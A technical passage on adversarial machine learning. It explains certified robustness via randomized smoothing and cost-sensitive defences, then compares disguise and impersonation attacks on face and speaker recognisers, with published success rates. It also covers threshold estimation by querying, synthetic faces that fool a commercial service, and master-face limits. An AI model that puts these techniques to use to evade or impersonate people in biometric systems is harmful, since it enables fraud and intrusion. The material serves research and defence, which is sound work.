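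Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The pictures were unusual, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs. Still, it shows that a network can resist small perturbations and have class boundaries where people wouldn't put them. A class that is close to an image for the network may therefore look plainly wrong to a person.

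### Guarantees against each aim

A stronger attack could lower any of the robustness scores above. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can succeed, and that size depends on the attacker's aim.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) introduced the standard form of randomized smoothing, a widely used method. The system makes many copies of an image and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value. An ordinary network labels each copy, and the system outputs the most common label. Let p_k be the share of noisy copies that get label k. This share comes from counting labels, so it isn't a softmax probability.

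Suppose an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r. The noisy copies move with it, but the old and new clouds of copies overlap, which limits how much any share can change. If Φ is again the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, a share p must stay between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

The share reaches these limits when the label's region is a half-space and the attacker moves straight away from it or towards it.

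Let a be the most common label and b any other. In the worst case, a's share falls to its lower limit while b's rises to its upper limit. Label a still beats b as long as Φ⁻¹(p_a) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_b) + r/σ, which means

r < (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)]

Ruling out a disguise requires a to beat every other label. The runner-up has the largest share among those labels, so it gives the smallest radius and determines the guarantee. Ruling out an impersonation of t only requires a to beat t, because t then can't win even if a third label overtakes a.

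Suppose σ is 0.5 and the office camera labels 80 percent of the noisy copies "Ines", 10 percent "Olga" and 0.1 percent "Paul". The values of Φ⁻¹ are 0.84, −1.28 and −3.09. The guaranteed radius is then

- against any disguise, 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53;
- against impersonating Paul, 0.25 × (0.84 + 3.09) = 0.98.

Between these two distances, the attacker may be able to make the camera identify Ines as Olga, but not as Paul.

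The most common label always gives the largest radius for the guarantee against Paul. Any label that stays ahead of his would also give a guarantee, but Olga's, with a share of 0.1, gives a radius of only 0.45. The most common label doesn't have to be correct. If the camera already mistook Ines for Olga in 80 percent of the copies, the same calculation would still rule out Paul up to a radius of 0.98.

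*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends this to any set of harmful labels. The radius then depends on the harmful label with the largest share. If 50 colleagues have access to the laboratory and the most likely of them has a share of 0.01, no perturbation smaller than 0.79 can get Ines in. As long as the most common label isn't harmful, removing labels from the harmful set never shrinks the radius. This matches the earlier result that adding acceptable labels never makes an attack harder.

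In practice, the defender has to estimate the shares from a limited number of copies. The standard procedure sets a lower limit on the top label's share and treats all the rest as belonging to a single rival. In the example, Olga's share would be 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the radius would fall from 0.53 to 0.42. This would understate the radius for Paul even more, because his real share is tiny. Xin and colleagues therefore put a separate upper limit on each harmful label's share and keep the larger of the two radii.

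The number of copies also limits the radius of such a guarantee. If "Paul" never appears among 10,000 copies, the defender can be 99.9 percent confident only that his share is below about 0.0007. Even if the defender knew that Ines's share was exactly 0.8, the radius could be at most about 1.01. A million copies would raise this limit only to 1.30.

### Weighting each error by its harm

In cost-sensitive robustness, the defender decides in advance how harmful each error is and records this in a table called a cost matrix. The entry C_jk is the harm of mistaking class j for class k, and is zero if that error doesn't matter. The defender can set these values separately for each use. Confusing two terrier breeds might be harmless in an app that sorts holiday photographs but serious in one that checks pedigrees.

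For each sensitive image, Xin and colleagues add up the costs of the errors that the certificates fail to rule out at a chosen distance ε. They then average these sums to measure the remaining risk. Suppose that taking Ines for Paul costs 10, taking her for Olga costs 1, and other errors cost nothing. At ε = 0.6, the certificate rules out Paul but not Olga, so the sum for the image of Ines is 1. A certificate against disguise would fail for this image. The sum can overstate the harm when several errors remain possible, because one altered image can cause only one of them.

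They also trained networks to enlarge the radii that matter most. The version of their work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 compares this method with four standard ways of training smoothed networks. The next table gives the percentage of sensitive images with a guarantee beyond a distance of 0.5, when σ is 0.5. Each figure for standard training is the best result among the four methods.

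| Errors that matter | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, cost-sensitive | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class taken for any other | 27.3 | 54.8 | 64.6 | 81.1 |
| Several classes taken for any other | 30.2 | 46.8 | 59.2 | 72.0 |
| One class taken for several chosen others | 45.2 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| One class taken for one chosen other | 58.0 | 92.4 | 90.2 | 94.7 |

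Part of the benefit comes from having to rule out fewer errors. On CIFAR-10, the simplest standard method, training on noisy images, gave guarantees for 22.3 percent of the images in the sensitive class when every error counted, and for 50.4 percent when only one wrong class counted. Cost-sensitive training raised the figures further without lowering overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was about 67 percent.

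Giving the sensitive images more weight in a standard method based on adversarial training achieves part of the same gain. When Xin and colleagues tried this simpler change, it reached 53.5 percent in the first row for CIFAR-10, close to the 54.8 percent their own method reached. The gap was larger when only one error mattered, with 92.4 percent for their method and 80.4 percent for the simpler one.

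They also compared it with an earlier cost-sensitive method by Zhang and Evans, using less noise. For a single harmful error on CIFAR-10, the two methods gave guarantees for similar shares of images, 93.5 and 92.4 percent, but overall accuracy was 80.9 percent with the new method and 61.2 percent with the old. In another test, they assigned a cost of 10 to mistaking a cat for a dog and a cost of 1 to mistaking it for a bird or a deer. The average remaining cost was 2.39 with the new method, 2.78 with the old, and 5.04 with training on noisy images alone.

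These experiments involve few classes or few harmful errors. A full cost matrix for ImageNet would need 999,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of different classes. The WordNet hierarchy could supply rough values, lower for classes in the same group and higher for classes in different groups, but similarity in meaning only loosely predicts how harmful it is to confuse two classes.

The most realistic test used photographs of skin lesions, which the network had to label benign or malignant. Calling a malignant lesion benign was weighted ten times as heavily as the reverse. Because each lesion had only one possible wrong label, the weights depended only on its true class. Cost-sensitive training raised the share of sensitive images with a guarantee to 34.4 percent, from 21.1 percent with the best standard method. It also improved recognition of malignant lesions without any attack, from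 25.0 to 41.3 percent, but the network still missed more than half of them.

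## Face and speaker recognition with an acceptance threshold

Many face and speaker recognisers can return "no match" instead of a name, and some check an input against only one person's record. With these systems, Ines can pass as Paul and still be recognisable as Ines. This is impossible with a closed-set classifier, which must pick one name from a list.

### How a recogniser accepts a match

Kilany and Mahfouz, in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe the usual steps in face recognition. The system finds the face in an image, aligns the eyes and other landmarks with standard positions, computes an embedding (the list of numbers that represents the face) and compares it with a stored one. In verification, the system checks one record, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. In identification, it searches a list of enrolled people.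 Speaker recognisers do the same with voice recordings.

Many systems compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Some systems use Euclidean distance instead, but for embeddings of length 1 the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so a threshold on one measure is equivalent to a threshold on the other.

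The system accepts a match when the similarity is at least τ. A higher τ means fewer false matches between strangers but more false rejections of the right person. Testers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two errors are equally common.

The eyeglass experiments applied thresholds to softmax probabilities, which depend on the scores for every class. Here, Ines's similarity to Paul's record doesn't depend on who else is on the list.

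### Two separate inequalities

Let s_j be the similarity between the altered input and person j's record. With y for Ines and t for Paul, the two aims become

disguise: s_y < τ

impersonation: s_t ≥ τ

Neither inequality includes the other person's record, so all four combinations can occur. Suppose τ is 0.40 and Ines tries four more pairs of glasses.

| Input | Similarity to Ines | Similarity to Paul | Disguise | Impersonation |
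|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses D | 0.25 | 0.55 | yes | yes |
| Glasses E | 0.48 | 0.55 | no | yes |
| Glasses F | 0.25 | 0.15 | yes | no |
| Glasses G | 0.62 | 0.20 | no | no |

Glasses E break the rule that a successful impersonation is also a disguise. The proof requires a single winner, but here Paul and Ines each get a separate yes-or-no answer. If the door camera reports only the best match above τ, it names Paul, and the rule holds for that answer. A system that lists every match above τ returns both names, and a detective who later compares the recording with Ines's record alone will get a match.

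Such double matches are possible because the regions around two records can overlap. No embedding is more similar to both records than the one halfway between them. If the records are perpendicular, its similarity to each is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so at any threshold up to that value some embeddings match both people.

An impersonation with high enough similarity to the target still guarantees a disguise. If Ines's and Paul's records are perpendicular, the squares of her similarities to them can't add up to more than 1. So if her similarity to Paul's record is above √(1 − τ²), her similarity to her own must be below τ. At τ = 0.40, this guarantee requires a similarity to Paul's record of about 0.92, while she needs only 0.40 to be accepted as Paul.

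### Impersonators who still match themselves

Zhou and Ling (2024), in *PPR*, measured how often double matches happen. They altered photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection, so that the network MobileFace would match each one to a chosen other person. They used seven attacks, each of which took 200 steps and changed pixel values by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. They then tested the altered photographs on FaceNet and IR152, two networks that the attacks hadn't used, with thresholds at which about one in 1,000 pairs of strangers would match.

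On MobileFace itself, between 0.3 and 15 percent of the successful impersonations still matched the attacker, depending on the attack. On the other two networks, 76 to 99 percent did. The published rates for one attack, DI, are enough to work out all four cases:

| The altered photograph matches | MobileFace (white-box) | FaceNet (black-box) | IR152 (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the target | 99.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
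| both people | 0.8% | 24.9% | 17.6% |
| neither | 0% | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| only the attacker | 0% | 56.9% | 80.2% |

On FaceNet, impersonation succeeded 32.9 percent of the time and disguise 18.2 percent. A closed-set classifier could never produce a higher rate for impersonation than for disguise. The attack was designed only to match the target and did nothing directly to move away from the attacker's own record, so these rates don't show that disguise is harder.

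The overlap between regions explains most of the pattern. On MobileFace, the attack kept moving the photograph's embedding towards the target long after it had passed the threshold, which took it out of the attacker's own region. On an unfamiliar network, the same change moves the embedding only part of the way and often leaves it where the two regions overlap.

Zhou and Ling point out that a photograph that gets a criminal accepted as the victim could also identify her to the police, which she would want to avoid. Adding a term to the loss that pushes the photograph away from her own record raised the disguise rate on FaceNet from 18 to 27 percent. Their own method undoes the smallest pixel changes and uses the freed pixels for new changes that favour disguise. It reached a disguise rate of about 36 percent, while the average black-box impersonation rate stayed at about 26 percent. On IR152,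 however, the disguise rate was only 7 percent.

### Two numbers that can't be compared

Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, report results that seem to show a very large gap between disguise and impersonation. They trained a network to generate a printed-looking patch for any person without running a new search each time. The patch cut mean average precision from 90 to 0.4 percent when used for disguise, but succeeded at impersonation only 27 percent of the time.

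Mean average precision measures the quality of a ranking. In re-identification, the system sorts a gallery of images by their similarity to a query image, ideally with the other images of the same person first. For each correct image, the tester computes the share of correct images from the top of the ranking down to that image, then averages these shares. If the gallery has two other images of Ines, in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. If a patch pushes them down to places 100 and 200, the average precision falls to 0.01. Mean average precision is the mean of these values over all queries.

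This calculation uses no threshold. An image of Ines in hundredth place may still be similar enough to count as a match, so a score of 0.4 percent doesn't mean that 99.6 percent of disguises succeeded. But the impersonation figure is the share of patched images whose similarity to the target passed a threshold. The two experiments also used different images (pedestrians filmed by several cameras for disguise, celebrity faces for impersonation) and different networks. With another network, ResNet-50, impersonation succeeded 54 percent of the time.

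The disguise result is still impressive. A patch with a random pattern lowered the score only to 75 percent, so covering part of the image can't explain the effect. On a network that the generator hadn't trained against, the score fell from 72 to 0.4 percent. But when Claudel and colleagues made the patch look natural, the score on that network was 43 percent, and shrinking the patch to a third of its size could raise the score to 60 percent.

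They also published average similarities for the celebrity faces, which do allow a comparison. On FaceNet, the impersonation patch raised the similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48 but lowered the similarity to the wearer only from 0.75 to 0.69. On average, patched faces were therefore still more similar to the wearer than to the target, even though the training had rewarded lowering the similarity to the wearer. This agrees with the double matches that Zhou and Ling found.

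### The same attacks used for both aims

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes a competition that allows a fairer comparison. Teams submitted face-verification systems, and the organisers attacked them with images altered to fool a different network. They used two of the attacks, PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM, for both disguise and impersonation. The table gives the success rates, along with each system's equal error rate on unaltered images.

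| System | Equal error rate, no attack | Disguise, PI-FGSM | Impersonation, PI-FGSM | Disguise, SI-FGSM | Impersonation, SI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.1% | 40.6% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| Gradient Ascent-0 | 12.9% | 27.6% | 13.9% | 20.8% | 10.9% |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 13.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
| SaeidUCC | 39.2% | 41.2% | 46.8% | 41.3% | 47.1% |

Disguise succeeded about twice as often as impersonation against the first three systems. Tremoço and colleagues write that disguise did more damage across all teams, but their figures show impersonation doing more damage to the fourth system. That system made so many mistakes without any attack that its figures are weak evidence about either kind of attack. Ordinary errors probably account for some of the other successes too, especially the 6.1 percent against the winning system.

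The organisers also tried two crude disguises that need no knowledge of any network. Drawing a grid of black lines over the face defeated the winning system 71 percent of the time, and corrupting the most significant bits of the pixel values did so 82 percent of the time. As in the transfer experiments, damaging an image can be enough for a disguise but not for an impersonation.

Official testing uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) terms for the two attackers. A biometric impostor tries to match someone else's record, and a biometric concealer tries not to match their own. These definitions fit the two inequalities. One person can be both, as Ines is when wearing glasses D.

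The competition also held a separate contest in detecting altered images. It scored detectors by the share of attacks they missed and the share of genuine images they wrongly flagged. These measures come from the ISO standard for presentation attacks, which include masks and printed photographs held up to a camera. The best overall detector missed 0.2 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of genuine images. The results pool disguise and impersonation, so they don't show which is easier to detect.

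NIST's large public evaluation of face technology, FATE, also covers presentation attacks, but Tremoço and colleagues note that it doesn't explicitly address adversarial machine learning. A good FATE result is therefore not evidence that a system would withstand the attacks in the table.

### "No match" as one more class

An identification system with a threshold combines the two kinds of rule. It names the person with the highest similarity if that similarity reaches τ, and otherwise answers "no match". The conditions for success are then

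disguise: s_y < max(τ, max_{j≠y} s_j)

impersonation: s_t ≥ max(τ, max_{j≠t} s_j)

apart from ties. In both formulas τ plays the part of one more rival, whose score is the same for every input. Adding a threshold is therefore like adding Lena to the camera's list while everyone else's scores stay fixed. It can make disguise easier and impersonation harder, but not the reverse.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) cleanly test this prediction in *AS2T*, although they had a different purpose. They attacked one speaker-recognition network, with the same ten enrolled speakers and the same targets, once as a closed-set system and once with a threshold. They had access to the network's internals and could change each value in the recording by at most 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives the success rate of the best loss they tried for each aim.

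| Speaker and aim | Closed-set, one step | With threshold, one step | Closed-set, two steps | With threshold, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled: disguise | 39% | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| Enrolled: impersonate a random speaker | 23% | 10% | 82% | 68% |
| Enrolled: impersonate the least similar speaker | 5% | 0.3% | 75% | 54% |
| Not enrolled: impersonate a random speaker | 82% | 34% | 99% | 93% |
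| Not enrolled: impersonate the least similar speaker | 57% | 2% | 98% | 79% |

Adding the threshold changed every figure in the predicted direction. With a one-step attack, it more than doubled the success rate of disguise and more than halved that of impersonation. The differences narrowed as the search improved, and after five steps attacks with every aim succeeded at least 99.8 percent of the time. The two-step attack made smaller changes than the one-step attack because each of its steps was a fifth as large, so the low one-step figures reflect poor search more than real resistance.

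Impersonation was easier for speakers who weren't enrolled. Chen, Zhao and colleagues explain that an enrolled speaker's own score starts well above the others, and the target's score has to overtake it. For an unenrolled speaker, all ten scores start at a similar level.

The threshold also changes which loss works best, because a speaker trying to avoid recognition can now succeed by getting "no match" and doesn't have to be mistaken for someone else. A loss that lowers the speaker's own score got 84 percent of enrolled voices rejected in one step, but it never made the system name somebody else. A loss designed to produce a wrong name did so 42 percent of the time.

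The ordinary margin loss works poorly for a stranger trying to impersonate a chosen speaker, because it can improve just by lowering the other speakers' scores, which doesn't help the target's score pass the acceptance threshold τ. In two steps, attacks using the margin loss succeeded 44 percent of the time, while attacks that only raised the target's score succeeded 93 percent. The usual advice about losses therefore holds for closed-set systems but can fail when there is a threshold.

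### Matching anyone on the list

A threshold also creates a third aim. Someone who isn't enrolled at all may want the system to accept her as anybody, so she needs at least one similarity to reach τ:

max_j s_j ≥ τ

Chen, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled home. If any family member can switch on the lights, an intruder can imitate whoever is easiest. To control a device restricted to the parents, the intruder must imitate one of them.

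The literature often calls this aim "untargeted", which can cause confusion with disguise. *Attacking Speaker Recognition With Deep Generative Models* (2018) uses the word for getting any label except "other", while *Phantom* (2026) counts being taken for an unknown person as a successful non-targeted attack. An attack that produces "no match" therefore succeeds only under the second definition. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) avoids the problem for verification by calling every attack there targeted, since the system can only accept or reject.

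Matching anyone gets easier as the list grows, even without an attack. If f is the chance that a stranger falsely matches one record, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N records is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If comparisons are independent and each has a false match rate of 0.0001, the chance that a visitor falsely matches at least one enrolled person is 9.5 percent with 1,000 people enrolled and 63 percent with 10,000. Real comparisons aren't independent, because some faces resemble many others. Suppose one visitor in ten has a false match rate of 0.001 and the rest never match anyone. The average rate is still 0.0001, but the chance with 1,000 people falls from 9.5 to 6.3 percent, because the false matches are concentrated on a few visitors. With or without independence, the chance can't exceed the number of people enrolled times the average false match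 rate, which is 10 percent for 1,000 people.

An operator can offset this by raising τ. In the speaker study, Chen, Zhao and colleagues set thresholds for 14 networks at the equal error rate, once for verification and once for identification among ten people. The threshold was higher for identification on all 14 networks. On the network they attacked, it rose from 0.42 to 0.49, but the equal error rate still went up from about 1 to 2.2 percent.

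A longer list of enrolled people can therefore affect an attacker by adding rivals to the chosen target or by leading the operator to raise τ to keep strangers out. In pure verification the target has no rivals, so enrolling more people changes nothing unless τ changes. Raising τ makes disguise easier and impersonation harder for everyone. The one-step results are consistent with this. With the lower verification threshold, 69 percent of enrolled speakers got themselves rejected and 57 percent of strangers passed as the chosen speaker. With the higher threshold and ten people enrolled, the figures were 84 and 34 percent, though some of the fall in impersonation may be due to the nine rivals.

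Attackers succeed much more often when they can match anyone enrolled than when they must match a particular person. In the same one-step test with ten people enrolled, strangers passed as somebody 95 percent of the time and as a randomly chosen target 34 percent of the time. By the earlier formula for effective rivals, the ten speakers were equivalent to about seven independent ones.

In *Who is Real Bob?* (2019), Chen, Chen and colleagues found a smaller gap on Microsoft Azure, a commercial service that returned no scores. They enrolled five speakers and made 100 altered recordings on a substitute system, each aimed at one of the five. Azure accepted 26 percent as the intended speaker and 41 percent as any of the five. When they doubled the noise limit, the figures rose to 34 and 57 percent. At both limits, Azure matched more than a third of the accepted recordings to a speaker other than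 the intended one.

If a system returns scores, an attacker can estimate its secret threshold. The method in *Who is Real Bob?* sets a provisional target slightly above the current highest score, alters the recording until its score reaches that target, and repeats this until the system accepts the voice. The score at that point is close to the threshold. For one system with a threshold of 1.45, the estimate was 1.47. When the attack used this estimate against an open-set system with five people enrolled, the system accepted the altered recording as the chosen speaker 99 percent of the time. The attack took about 4,300 queries on average.

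In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic faces that don't look like the target. Amazon's commercial face-comparison service still accepted them as the target more than 93 percent of the time at its default threshold. The attack needed only one batch of 100 query images. Because the faces were synthetic, the attackers didn't have to hide their own identity in the images.

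### How many people one face can match

With a master face, an attacker could get in without knowing who is on the list. How many people one face can match depends on how the records are spread out. Suppose m records have length 1 and every pair has similarity c. The best single embedding points along their sum, and its similarity to each of them is

√((1 + (m − 1)c) / m)

It matches all m people if this is at least τ. When c is below τ², solving for m gives

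m ≤ (1 − c) / (τ² − c)

and when c is τ² or more there is no limit.

A small increase in the similarity between records can greatly increase how many people one embedding can match. At τ = 0.40, the limit is 6 people if their records are perpendicular, 15 if every pair of records has a similarity of 0.10, and 85 if the similarity is 0.15. At 0.16 or above, there is no limit.

Claudel and colleagues measured an average similarity between strangers' faces, c, of about 0.2 on FaceNet and 0.67 on ResNet-50. As the number of people m grows, the highest similarity a single embedding can have to all of them at once approaches the square root of c, which is 0.45 for FaceNet and 0.82 for ResNet-50. Two images of the same person had an average similarity of 0.75 on FaceNet and 0.85 on ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, a single embedding could therefore be almost as similar to everyone as two images of the same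 person are to each other, and no threshold would separate it well from genuine images. On FaceNet, a threshold of 0.60 would limit the embedding to five people if all pairs were equally similar.

Real records are not spread evenly through the embedding space. Kim and colleagues report that people who share an attribute such as gender or race occupy a common part of it. A master face would probably match many people in one such group and few outside it, so its success would depend on which people are enrolled as well as how many.

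There are also practical reasons to doubt that an attacker could reach these limits. The formula concerns embeddings, and the attacker still has to find an image that produces the right one. A long list usually calls for a higher τ, which lowers the number of people one face can match. The image also has to work on a network the attacker may never have seen. In that setting, the attacks Zhou and Ling tested matched a single chosen person only 5 to 33 percent of the time.
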